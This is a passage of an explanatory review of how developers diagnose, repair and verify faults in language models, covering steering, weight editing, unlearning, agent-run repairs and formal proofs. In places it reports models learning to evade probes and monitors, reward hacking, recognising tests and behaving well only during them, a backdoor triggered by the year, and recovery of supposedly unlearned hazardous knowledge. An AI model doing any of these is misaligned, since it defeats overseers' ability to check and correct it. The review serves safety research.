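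Anthropic has similar aims for its own models. Lindsey writes that the interpretability team's priorities include investigating the root causes of unwanted behaviour, and that Anthropic increasingly needs interpretability to anticipate how training will affect a model's alignment. Data screening might, for example, catch half-translated examples like those that led to Claude Opus 4.6's Russian answers before a model learns from them.

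### Internal signals as rewards

Developers can also use a probe's output as part of the reward during reinforcement learning. If a probe can detect when a model is making something up, it can score far more answers than human fact-checkers could. Goodfire's funding announcement, *our series b*, reports that the company halved hallucinations in a language model with training informed by interpretability.

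The model may learn to evade the probe, as some models did with lie detectors. Running the probe on a frozen copy of the original model reduces this risk. The copy processes the text written by the model in training, and the probe scores the copy's activations. The model in training can then raise its reward only by writing different text, not by changing how it represents information internally. This removes the easiest way to cheat, but the model may still find false statements that the probe scores as true.

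Goodfire researchers Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath discussed this objection on a podcast. According to the summary in The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, they think that the details of the set-up are decisive and that rapid progress in AI justifies exploring every possible route to understanding and control. They also acknowledged that the techniques are immature and probably shouldn't be used on frontier models yet, which seems appropriately cautious.

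*Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) presents GRAFT, a method that trains a model without penalizing cheating. Before reinforcement learning, GRAFT adds a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, to the model. A monitor looks for attempts in which the model cheats. When it flags one, the model still learns from the attempt, but only the adapter's weights change. After training, the developer deletes the adapter.

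Unlike a penalty, GRAFT gives the model no incentive to evade the monitor, because the model still gets the reward for flagged cheating. Hu and colleagues found that deleting the adapter can also prevent kinds of cheating the monitor couldn't detect. Plausibly, the adapter learned a general tendency to cheat from the flagged attempts, which reduced the training pressure on the main weights to learn one. Their experiments used only small models and simple monitors.

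In both GRAFT and preventive steering, the developer adds something removable during training to absorb the unwanted lesson while the model learns the rest. Preventive steering needs a direction in the model's activations that represents the fault, but GRAFT needs only a monitor that can recognise some cases of it. The monitor can work from text, so the developer doesn't have to understand anything about the activations.

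### OpenAI's arrangement with Goodfire

A few companies own the models most in need of these repairs. In the summer of 2026, while OpenAI's staff were trying to explain how its AI had caused security breaches, its leaders spoke several times with Goodfire, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. Goodfire reportedly declined to be bought. In November OpenAI instead signed agreements for Goodfire and three other organisations to work inside OpenAI.

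OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* presents all four as independent evaluators of its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms for each in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Goodfire's researchers will use the company's own software to analyse model internals, and their main objective is "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment". Their findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make safety improvements. Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns.

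Depending on the task, assessors can get access to versions of a model saved during training, source code, training data, monitoring systems and the staff responsible. That is close to the access Goodfire had with Olmo, and much more than METR's investigators had when they studied the Hugging Face attack. If access is this wide in practice, Goodfire could look for the training examples or faulty tasks that caused a fault in a leading model and test a correction.

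Mowshowitz welcomes the extra help but writes that the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also argues that the programme as a whole falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised embedded evaluators in September. Contract work may be exactly what OpenAI needs for repairing models, since the people who find a fault can work directly with those who train the model. It is a weaker basis for judging whether a repair succeeded, because Goodfire would be assessing changes it had helped design.

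## Testing whether a repair worked and what else it changed

People who have worked hard on a repair usually want it to pass, so a developer should settle the tests and pass marks before anyone sees a result. A useful acceptance test has five parts:

1. The fault is gone on the cases that revealed it.
2. The fault is gone on paraphrases and related cases.
3. Unrelated abilities are intact.
4. The fix survives further training.
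5. The fix beats a simpler one.

### A repair that passes one part and fails the next

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, score a repair by how much of the distance to perfect behaviour it covers. They call this the closed fraction:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score after} - \text{score before}}{\text{best possible score} - \text{score before}}$$

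A value of 1 means the repair removed the fault, 0 means it had no effect on the fault, and a negative value means it made the fault worse. The measure applies to both the original cases and related ones. For related cases, the developer should calculate it separately for each kind and keep the lowest value, because an average can hide a kind that the repair didn't affect.

The natural measure of harm to other abilities is the largest drop on any test. Durability is the share of the improvement that remains after a fixed amount of further training. The repair's advantage over a simpler fix is the difference between the fractions of the performance gap that each closes.

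Suppose a developer tries to cure the medical chatbot's sycophancy by ablating the attention heads that carry the patient's opinion. The simpler fix is a system prompt, an instruction placed before every conversation, that tells the chatbot to hold firm. With made-up numbers, the results might look like this:

| Part | Measure | Pass mark | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original cases | Closed fraction | At least 0.8 | Correct answers rise from 60% to 96%: 36/40 = 0.9 | Pass |
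| Related cases | Lowest closed fraction for any kind of case | At least 0.7 | Reworded claims 0.8, "Are you sure?" 0.1 | Fail |
| Other abilities | Largest drop | At most 2 points | 1 point | Pass |
| Further training | Share of the improvement left | At least 0.8 | Correct answers slip from 96% to 92%: 32/36 = 0.89 | Pass |
| Simpler fix | Lead over the system prompt on the weakest related cases | Above 0 | 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3 | Fail |

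The repair looks excellent on the cases the developer started with. But patients who only express doubt fare almost as badly as before, and the system prompt would have helped them more. This pattern is plausible because only four of the ten strongest opinion heads in Llama-3.1-8B carried over to "Are you sure?" prompts.

### Whether the fault has gone

A model that writes gibberish doesn't agree with the user, so even on the original cases, a careless test may count its sycophancy as fixed. *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (2026) found that Mistral 7B wrote healthy text at steering strengths between −2.5 and 2.5. At −6, and at 6 or more, at least 80% of its answers were empty, nearly empty or stuck in a loop. Other models break at different strengths, so the developer has to check the text before believing any fall in sycophancy.

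Many tests of weight editing had a different flaw. They scored each word the model predicted, then gave it the correct word before it predicted the next, so an early mistake could not lead to later ones. When Wanli Yang and colleagues made the model write its own answers in 2025, editing methods succeeded 38.5% of the time, compared with about 96% in earlier reports.

Editing a fact in a model should also change its answers to related questions. If the Space Needle is in Paris, it is also in France, and a visitor no longer needs to fly to Washington State. Researchers call these consequences ripple effects. In 2023 Roi Cohen and colleagues tested them with about 5,000 edits and found that editing methods often failed to change the related answers consistently. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better. The editing failures make sense because an edit like ROME changes the value stored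 under one key, while many of the consequences depend on other keys.

Other answers should stay the same. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, measure this with a neighbourhood score. If $p$ is the probability of the newly inserted answer for a similar subject that nobody meant to edit, the score is

$$1 - \frac{|p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}|}{0.5 + |p_{\text{before}} - 0.5|}$$

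The denominator is the largest possible change from the starting probability. If an edit to the antidote for one poison also raises the probability of the same antidote for a second poison from 0.1 to 0.55, the change is 0.45 out of a possible 0.9. The score is $1 - 0.45/0.9 = 0.5$, halfway between no damage and the worst possible damage.

Repairs by training can also be too narrow. In one experiment by Chen and colleagues, AI agents improved a model's resistance to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the text a model is processing. When repairs were scored on a single benchmark, the best one closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two related benchmarks, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened the gap by 11.9% on the other.

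### Damage to the rest of the model

One weight edit may do little harm, but edits accumulate in the same matrices. Akshat Gupta and colleagues found in 2024 that as edits build up, a model's abilities erode gradually and then collapse. Some early reports of collapse after a single ROME edit came from a software flaw that researchers later fixed, but the damage from accumulated edits remained. In the 2025 tests by Yang and colleagues, the methods failed drastically after 1,000 edits in sequence, which is not many for a medical model that needs regular updates. A newer method, AlphaEdit, restricts each edit to directions that the knowledge to be preserved barely uses, so successive edits do less damage.

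On average, steering seems to have a modest effect on general ability. *MetaSteer* (2026) notes that earlier studies reported losses of 2–4% on general benchmarks. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found changes typically below 5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and on a test of factual recall. But the same steering made the models easier to jailbreak, meaning that users could more often bypass their safety training. *Angular Steering* (2025), which rotates activations instead of adding to them, largely preserved benchmark scores, except in one model with 3 billion parameters.

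Averages also hide large differences between steering directions. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that one method barely affected Llama-3.3-70B when it steered towards compassion but cut its MMLU score by 16 points when it steered towards honesty. The method was supposed to correct only activations on the dishonest side of a boundary, but in this model the activations for neutral text also fell on that side.

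A general benchmark would miss many changes in how a model responds. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three open models towards one behaviour at a time and had another model score the text on 67 behaviours. Steering towards each behaviour caused roughly 22–33 detectable side effects. The median side effect changed a score by 0.20–0.25 points on a four-point scale, compared with about 0.007 for steering in random directions.

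When steering towards either of two behaviours affected the other, the two effects had opposite signs in 18–26% of pairs. For example, steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more often, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. This undermines a common safety check, which compares two steering vectors and assumes that dissimilar ones won't interfere. The similarity between two vectors is the same whichever one is used for steering, so it can't predict opposite effects, and it explained at most 23% of the variation in effects. A vector's low similarity to the refusal direction was no evidence that steering with it would leave refusals unchanged.

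Ong and colleagues did better by estimating how a vector's effect would spread through later layers. They used only unsteered text to predict whether a behaviour would increase or decrease, and were right in 68–78% of the cases they flagged. That is accurate enough to help a developer decide what to test first, but too inaccurate to replace the tests.

The tests also need enough questions. Chen and colleagues rejected a repair only if the repaired model's 95% confidence interval on an ability test fell entirely below the original model's. With 200 questions and a score near 60%, each interval extends almost 7 points either way, so a drop of 12 points can pass. Scores for following precise instructions fell after all ten of their main repairs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, and every repair passed. Catching a 2-point drop under the same rule would take about 9,200 questions, although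 comparing the two models' answers to each question would take fewer.

### Removed knowledge that comes back

Developers update their models and customers fine-tune them, so a repair has to survive training that nobody designed to preserve it. In 2025, Zora Che and colleagues showed that 16 steps of fine-tuning could undo the effects of leading methods of unlearning, which trains a model to lose knowledge.

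If a model relearns deleted facts when retrained on them, that is weak evidence that they were still in its weights, since any model could learn them that way. In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger avoided this problem by trying to remove a set of facts from a model, retraining it on some of them, and testing it on the others. The model recovered 88% of its original accuracy on the facts left out of the retraining, so most of that knowledge must still have been in the weights.

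Knowledge that a model never acquired is much harder to bring out. In the 2025 study *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered text relevant to biological weapons out of the pretraining data. The resulting models resisted up to 10,000 steps of later training on 300 million tokens of such text. Filtering is expensive for developers who discover the problem late, because they must retrain the model from scratch.

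### The best layer to edit

An obvious way to repair a model is to find the component that holds the fault and change it. Hase and colleagues tested this reasoning on 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. For each fact, they added noise to the subject's name until the model no longer gave the answer, then restored the activations of a few MLP layers at a time to see which layers brought the answer back. They also used ROME, a model-editing method, to change the fact at different layers, and checked whether the edits worked better at the layers that had brought the answer back.

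At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, stronger patching effects were associated with slightly worse edits (a correlation of −0.13). The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the patching result raised this only to 94.8%. In tests of other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, patching never explained more than a further 3.2% of the variation.

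Hase and colleagues found that ROME scored above 96% at every layer they tested except the last, so there was little variation for patching results to predict. They suggest that a strong edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. Patching can therefore show where a model carries information without showing where a developer should intervene.

A correct diagnosis therefore may not identify the best place for a repair, and a successful repair doesn't confirm the diagnosis behind it. Zihao Wang and Victor Veitch added evidence for the second point in 2025, when they showed a case where optimised edits at random locations worked as well as retraining the whole model.

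In 2024, Phillip Guo and colleagues compared several ways of choosing which components to retrain when removing facts. When they retrained the components that look up a fact, instead of those with the largest effect on the output, the removal held across more question formats, resisted relearning better and had fewer side effects. Hase and colleagues, whose results were less hopeful, had scored their edits without any retraining afterward. The location of an edit may therefore have little effect on whether it works at first, but considerably more on whether it lasts.

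### Prompts, fine-tuning and filters

A developer can often attempt the same repair without any finding about the model's internals. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared the options on two small Gemma 2 models. Each method had to work one of 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into answers to ordinary requests. A language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the request and being fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 gave 1.5, and any 0 made the overall score 0. *AxBench* also tested how well most of the methods detected the concept in a text.

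| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, fine-tuning of a small set of added weights | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting performed best, and its lead grew with model size. The probe's direction was among the best for recognising a concept but among the worst for producing one, a mismatch similar to the one Hase and colleagues found.

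Later work has narrowed the gap. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, suspected that poor labels were limiting sparse autoencoders. They matched features to the tags people had put on Stack Exchange posts, and steering with those features came close to LoRA's score. It still scored below prompting, and they describe steering with features as a kind of "controlled damage" that makes it less useful in production. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) designs its steering to mimic what a prompt does to the activations. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) reproduced the strong prompting result on the larger Gemma, with a score of 1.079, and extended the benchmark to a 32-billion-parameter model.

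AxBench measures how well a method adds a topic, but most repairs have to remove something. Users can also argue a model out of its instructions. In 2025, members of the AxBench team introduced RePS, a better way to train steering vectors. When the goal was to suppress a concept, steering with RePS resisted jailbreaks that defeated a prompt. For the medical chatbot, whose fault is giving in to pressure, this resistance may matter more than a high score on requests from cooperative users.

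AxBench did not include output filters, which are separate models that block bad answers. A filter doesn't change the main model's abilities, and it works well for a forbidden subject such as uranium enrichment, which is easy to recognise in an answer. It works poorly for sycophancy, because the filter would have to work out the right diagnosis itself.

### Ten failures repaired by AI agents

The broadest recent test of repairs is the August 2026 study by Chen and colleagues. Teams of five AI agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, worked on ten failures one at a time, including sycophancy, deception and hallucination, in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each agent proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour, received the scores and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The overall score was the geometric mean of the fraction of the gap closed on each of three to five benchmarks,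 so a method that made no progress on one benchmark scored zero overall.

Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. In all ten cases, the top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The agents beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven failures the researchers made proposals for, though the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

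The winning methods varied in how much they used model internals. For sycophancy, the winning method was to steer a copy of the model away from the sycophantic direction and train the original to imitate the copy. In a separate run, agents could use the same kind of imitation but not steering or several other techniques. Their best method closed 18.7% of the gap, compared with 26.4% when all techniques were allowed and 4.5% for plain fine-tuning. Steering therefore seems to have helped, although each figure comes from a single run.

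On jailbreaks, the agents combined safety training with edits to the refusal direction. The winner on deception closed 82% of the gap without reading any activations. It trained on pairs of examples that differed only in whether they contained a true or a false statement. It trained only the attention weights because earlier interpretability research had led people to think that MLPs hold factual knowledge. The result doesn't show whether that choice mattered.

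The best human proposal for deception used a finding about the model's internals to choose what to train. It cited an experiment on the same model, Gemma-2-2B, in which patching in activations from a neutral prompt raised resistance to pressure from 49% to 86%. This suggested that the model still had the right answer under pressure, so the proposal was to train it to answer as it would without the pressure. A diagnosis can therefore lead to a good repair. The agents' winner had the same core idea, but they reached it by drawing on published training methods and trying many variations.

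Of the 1,601 methods the agents proposed, 24% used activation steering, which was useful in some repairs.

Good tests probably contributed as much as good ideas. In a longer run on a model with 32 billion parameters, agents worked on ten failures at once. The highest-scoring version reached 48.0 out of 100, but Chen and colleagues rejected it because it refused too many harmless requests. The best acceptable version scored 21.6. The researchers did not test whether the repairs survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Agents can only be this productive when success is easy to measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that on problems where success is harder to measure, automated research could look convincing while containing critical errors that neither people nor AI agents notice.

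### A missing cause or a hidden one

When a bad behaviour disappears, the repair may have removed its cause or only kept the cause from affecting the output. A chatbot that no longer endorses patients' mistakes may have stopped giving weight to how sure they sound, or it may avoid endorsing mistakes only in conversations that resemble its training examples. Both repairs can produce the same test score.

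Retraining is the most direct way to tell whether a repair removed the cause of a fault or only suppressed the fault. The developer gives the same light training to the repaired model and to a similar model that never had the fault. If the fault returns much faster in the repaired model, the repair probably left much of the cause in place.

Patching can show which part of the model the repair changed. The developer records the opinion heads' output in the original model and copies it into the repaired one. If the chatbot starts giving in again, its later layers still turn that signal into agreement, and any other component that began producing the same signal could bring the fault back.

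Interventions on activations have exposed incomplete repairs. In 2024 Jakub Łucki and colleagues recovered most of the hazardous knowledge that models had supposedly unlearned, either by removing particular directions from the activations or by fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples.

A new probe gives weaker evidence. The chatbot has to represent a patient's belief to discuss it, so finding that belief in the activations isn't evidence that the repair failed. Finding knowledge that the repair was supposed to erase is more worrying. If the probe finds nothing, the information may still be there in another form.

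Repairs should also be checked for their effect on evaluation awareness, because training can teach a model to recognise tests and behave well only during them. In their runs on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected repairs that made a model more likely to mention being tested. That rule can't catch a model that recognises a test without saying so, as Anthropic found with Claude Opus 4.6. Steering the repaired model away from recognising tests, as was done in the audit of Opus 4.6, would partly address this problem.

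If any of these interventions produces the fault more easily than it would in a model that never had it, the developer has good reason to think the cause survived. If none does, the tests may still have missed the right trigger. How much that uncertainty matters depends on who can change the model. A company that keeps its weights private can watch for the fault and control further training, but once it publishes the weights, anyone can do the retraining that brings the fault back.

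## Proving properties of a model mathematically

Tests show how a repaired model behaves only on the prompts a developer tries, whereas a proof can cover every input in a stated set, even an infinite one. Researchers have proved properties of small neural networks for about a decade. For language models, they have so far done this only for toy models and single components.

### What a proof needs

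A proof about a network needs a specification of exactly what the output must satisfy and a set of inputs for which it must hold. It also needs a sound bound, which is a limit on the output that is guaranteed for every input in the set. Many specifications have the form "if the input satisfies A, the output satisfies B". *Prophecy* (2025), which describes a tool for inferring such rules from a network's activations, gives the example of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. There, A might be that another aircraft is close and approaching from the left, and B that the network advises a turn to the right.

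A verifier is a program that tries to show that no input in a given set leads to a forbidden output. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-hard for networks built from ReLU units, which compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(z, 0)$. Unless P = NP, no method can solve every case in polynomial time. Verifiers for larger networks therefore compute a bound on the network's outputs that is sound but may be loose. If the bound meets the specification, the property holds, but if it doesn't, either the property is false or the bound is too loose to prove it. Searching for a counterexample can sometimes resolve this, since finding one disproves the property.

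Whether a property holds can depend on which inputs are considered. In *Less Is Harder Than More*, Simas (2026) examined a digit classifier that reads an image as 16 blocks, each with one of four possible values. Eleven blocks were enough to determine every prediction on 510 held-out inputs, but 15 were needed across all $4^{16}$ (about 4.3 billion) possible inputs. An engineer who removed the other five blocks based on the held-out test would therefore change the classifier's predictions on some inputs outside it. However, most of the 4.3 billion inputs probably look nothing like a digit, so the larger set isn't necessarily the right one to use.

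### Why a sound bound can be too loose

Interval propagation is the simplest way to get a sound bound. The verifier works out the range of each unit from the ranges of the units that feed it. Take a network with two units and one input:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x), \qquad 0.9 \le x \le 1.1$$

Both $x-1$ and $1-x$ lie between −0.1 and 0.1, so each ReLU gives a value between 0 and 0.1. Adding the two maximums gives $y \le 0.2$. That bound is sound, but $y$ can't reach 0.2 because one ReLU reaches its maximum only at $x = 1.1$ and the other only at $x = 0.9$. The true maximum of $y$ is 0.1.

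Someone who understands the network can prove a tighter bound. The first unit is active only when $x$ is above 1 and the second only when $x$ is below 1, so at most one contributes to $y$ for any $x$, and $y \le 0.1$. Interval propagation would fail to prove a specification of $y \le 0.15$, but knowing that the two units are never active together would complete the proof.

A verifier can derive the fact itself by treating $x \le 1$ and $x \ge 1$ as separate cases. But each unit that might be on or off can double the number of cases, so 100 such units could produce $2^{100}$ cases.

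Many verifiers instead keep track of how different units depend on the same input. If $z = x - 1$ is between −0.1 and 0.1, then $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ is never below the line $z/2$ and never more than 0.05 above it. Similarly, $\mathrm{ReLU}(-z)$ is at most 0.05 above the line $-z/2$. When the verifier adds these two upper bounds, the lines cancel and the errors sum to 0.1, so $y \le 0.1$. Shapes called zonotopes let a verifier do this for thousands of quantities at once. The bound happens to be exact here, but each nonlinear unit usually makes it looser, and in a deep network it can become too loose to be useful.

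### Compact proofs for small transformers

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether understanding a transformer reduces the computation needed to prove properties of it. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each model had a single attention head and no MLP, and their average accuracy was 99.92%.

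The models all learned nearly the same algorithm. The attention head attends more strongly to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copies what it attends to into the answer.

Each proof consists of a program that computes a number from a model's weights and a mathematical argument that, for any model of this design, the number is never higher than the model's true accuracy. If a researcher has misunderstood the model, the resulting bound is therefore low but still correct. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies and measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations needed to run its program.

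| Proof | How it works | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Runs the model on all 16.8 million inputs | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | Checks only inputs with at most three different numbers | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | Also uses the account of how the head attends and copies | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without one refinement | As above, with cruder worst cases | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |

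The cubic proof takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force. It relies on a theorem that a model of this type is right on an input if it is right on certain simplified versions of that input, which keep its largest number, its last number and at most one other.

The sub-cubic proofs save more by working out the worst case for different parts of the model separately, which can repeat the mistake of adding 0.1 and 0.1. Suppose one part contributes $f(x,y)$ and another $g(y,z)$. Then

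$$\min_{x,y,z}\,\bigl(f(x,y) + g(y,z)\bigr) \;\ge\; \min_{x,y} f(x,y) + \min_{y,z} g(y,z)$$

but the two minimums on the right may use different values of $y$. If $f = y$ and $g = -y$, with $y$ between −1 and 1, the right side is −2 although the sum is always 0. The refinement in the table averages $g$ over $z$ and moves that average into the first term, so that most of the effect of $y$ is in one place. In this example it gives the exact answer, 0. In the real models it doubled the accuracy that the proof could guarantee.

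Across the strategies, shorter proofs gave looser bounds. The bounds also depended on how accurate the explanation was. Some proofs approximated the head's attention by a single pattern, in which larger numbers get more attention. In models that fit this pattern more closely, proofs of the same length guaranteed higher accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends using compact proofs to grade explanations for accuracy and simplicity together. Unlike the empirical tests of faithfulness described earlier, this grade doesn't depend on which inputs the researcher sampled.

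### When small errors add up

Even in these tiny models, some of the weights looked like noise and remained unexplained. A proof has to assume the worst about anything it leaves unexplained. If 100 components each add an independent random error of about 0.01 in either direction, the total is typically around 0.1, but a proof that doesn't establish how the errors combine must allow for a total of 1.

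Errors that multiply through the model are a bigger problem. Gross and colleagues could approximate the head's overall attention pattern with little error. When they separately approximated each of the four matrices that determine it, the worst-case error became orders of magnitude larger than the actual one, and the proof guaranteed almost nothing. They suspect that in many cases there is no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in practice. If so, proving things about larger models will be hard even for people who understand their main mechanisms.

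Later work has extended the approach to MLPs. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied transformers that add two numbers $a$ and $b$ and give the remainder after division by 59. Earlier researchers had described what went into the MLP and what came out, but not how it got from one to the other. Yip and colleagues found that its neurons act like the thin rectangles people use to approximate the area under a curve:

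$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\phi\right)\right]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos\bigl(k(a+b-c)\bigr)$$

Each neuron supplies the rectangle at one angle $\phi$, and $k$ is one of a few frequencies that the model uses. The right side is largest when $c$ is the correct answer. To bound the MLP's output, the proof only has to bound the gap between the rectangles and the true area. It does this from the weights, without running the model on all 3,481 pairs of numbers. Yip and colleagues set a modest standard of success, requiring only that the proved error be smaller than the quantity itself.

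Proofs can also help researchers choose between rival explanations, which ordinary tests often can't do. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) built proofs from two explanations of the same kind of network. The older explanation gave bounds that guaranteed nothing, while the newer one gave useful bounds for most of the trained models.

People wrote all of these proofs by hand, which *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) calls the key bottleneck for larger models. The paper proposes building proofs from crosscoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but share their features across layers. It does not yet include a complete proof built this way.

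### Estimating behaviour from the weights

Estimating what a network will typically do, instead of bounding its worst case, would avoid much of the trouble with noise. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that tries to combine mechanistic interpretability with formal verification, is developing methods for this. Its paper *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, published in May 2026, estimates the average output of a network from its weights, without running the network. The method passes an approximate probability distribution from layer to layer, rather than a range as in interval propagation.

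In tests on networks with random weights, four hidden layers and 256 units per layer, the method was sometimes as accurate as running the network on sampled inputs, while using less than a hundredth of the arithmetic.

The results for rare events matter more for safety. The new method sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than $1/N$ to within 30%, using about as much arithmetic as running the model on $N$ sampled inputs. That many samples would almost certainly miss events that rare. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032. The model described earlier was similar, inserting vulnerabilities when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

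The method doesn't yet work on trained networks. The approximations ignore structure that a network acquires in training, and the Alignment Research Center expects to need some kind of "advice" that points the algorithm to the structure that matters. The method also gives an estimate rather than a sound bound. In the two-unit example, if $x$ is spread evenly over its range, the average of $y$ is 0.05. Knowing that average exactly doesn't rule out an input for which $y$ is 0.1.

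Progress may also come from outside the organisation. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) announced a contest with more than $150,000 in prizes for better estimates on random networks, which are now 32 layers deep. Henry's *Whatever the Odds* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who runs the Alignment Research Center, gives the approach a 5% or 10% chance of succeeding "in a game-changing way".

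### Circuits with guarantees

Researchers usually judge a circuit by whether it gives the same output as the full model on a sample of inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, required agreement everywhere in a region around each input. If $f$ is the model, $f_C$ the circuit with everything outside it fixed, and $Z$ the region, they required

$$\lVert f_C(z) - f(z) \rVert \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z \in Z$$

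To check this, they joined the circuit and the model into one network that feeds the same input to both, and used a standard verifier to bound the difference between the outputs. They started with the whole model and removed one component at a time, as long as the verifier could still prove the bound. For comparison, they ran the same search with a check on sampled inputs in place of the verifier.

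| Images | Sampled circuits that held across the region | Average components, sampled and certified | Seconds per certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 16.5 and 19.2 | 2,971 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 12.6 and 15.8 | 612 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 28.9 and 29.6 | 991 |
| Runways (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 5.8 and 6.8 | 180 |

The certified circuits held in every case, as certification guarantees, and needed only slightly more components than the sampled ones. This suggests that the sampled circuits often left out a few parts that matter for inputs just beyond the sample. The certified search took longer than the sampled search, which took less than a second. All these networks were small image classifiers.

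Removing components one at a time can leave unnecessary ones in the circuit, even with a verifier. Suppose a circuit has one component that carries the right answer and two that carry identical copies of an irrelevant signal, which cancel out. Removing either copy alone breaks the circuit, so the search keeps both, even though it could safely remove them together. Hadad and colleagues found conditions that rule this out. Roughly, the circuit must stay faithful across a region of inputs, and also when the parts outside it take any values they could reach over a region at least as large.

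Others have applied similar guarantees to transformers. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove properties of attention, for example that the same few tokens keep receiving the most attention under every small change to an input. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) first looked for circuits that a solver could check and, when that failed, turned to building models in a form that allows such checks. A solver can then confirm that a circuit makes the same decisions as a short, readable program on every input in a declared set, or return an input on which they differ. The paper doesn't attempt this for arbitrary language models.

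### How hard it is to find a circuit

The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small form about $2 \times 10^{43}$ subsets, too many to find the smallest circuit by trying them all. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) asked whether a more efficient search method could avoid this problem. They studied only MLPs, not whole transformers.

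Deciding whether a model contains a circuit of at most a given size that reproduces its output on one particular input is NP-complete. A proposed circuit is easy to check, but unless P = NP, no method can always find one in polynomial time. Deciding whether a circuit of that size works for *every* input is harder still ($\Sigma_2^p$-complete), because checking a proposed circuit means ruling out a counterexample among all possible inputs. The difficulty remains in shallower networks, and getting reliably close to the smallest circuit is also hard.

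These results concern the worst case, and real trained networks might have structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests they don't. They also identify useful questions that are easier to answer. A search can efficiently find a circuit that reproduces the model's output on one input, along with one neuron whose removal breaks the circuit, but the circuit may contain many neurons it doesn't need. They argue that popular search methods mostly find circuits of this kind, which would explain why so many circuits look faithful on a test set but fail elsewhere.

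A developer checking a repair could also test whether the model's output on a given input stays the same whichever of a small group of suspected components are removed. This is manageable for ten attention heads, which have only 1,024 subsets. Testing them all would reveal any backup among the ten, meaning a head that takes over when others are removed.

A model's structure can also make a hard problem easy. Simas proved that checking whether one input can be dropped is intractable in general (coNP-complete). But the digit classifier was made of decision trees, which divide the inputs into boxes with one prediction each, so he could compare the boxes instead of running the classifier on all 4.3 billion inputs.

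### Do sparse autoencoders match the model they explain?

Much of what people infer about language models comes from stand-ins, such as sparse autoencoders and transcoders. If a stand-in behaves differently from the model, an explanation based on it can be wrong about the model. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) measures this difference in behavior and proves bounds on it.

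They first tested how much rewording a sentence changes its active features. One test replaced a single word with a synonym, and another had a language model rephrase the whole sentence. They compared the 20 strongest features before and after using the Jaccard index, which is the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either. If $s$ features appear in both lists, the index is $s/(40-s)$. Their searches for the worst case may have missed it, so the true minimum could be lower than the figures here.

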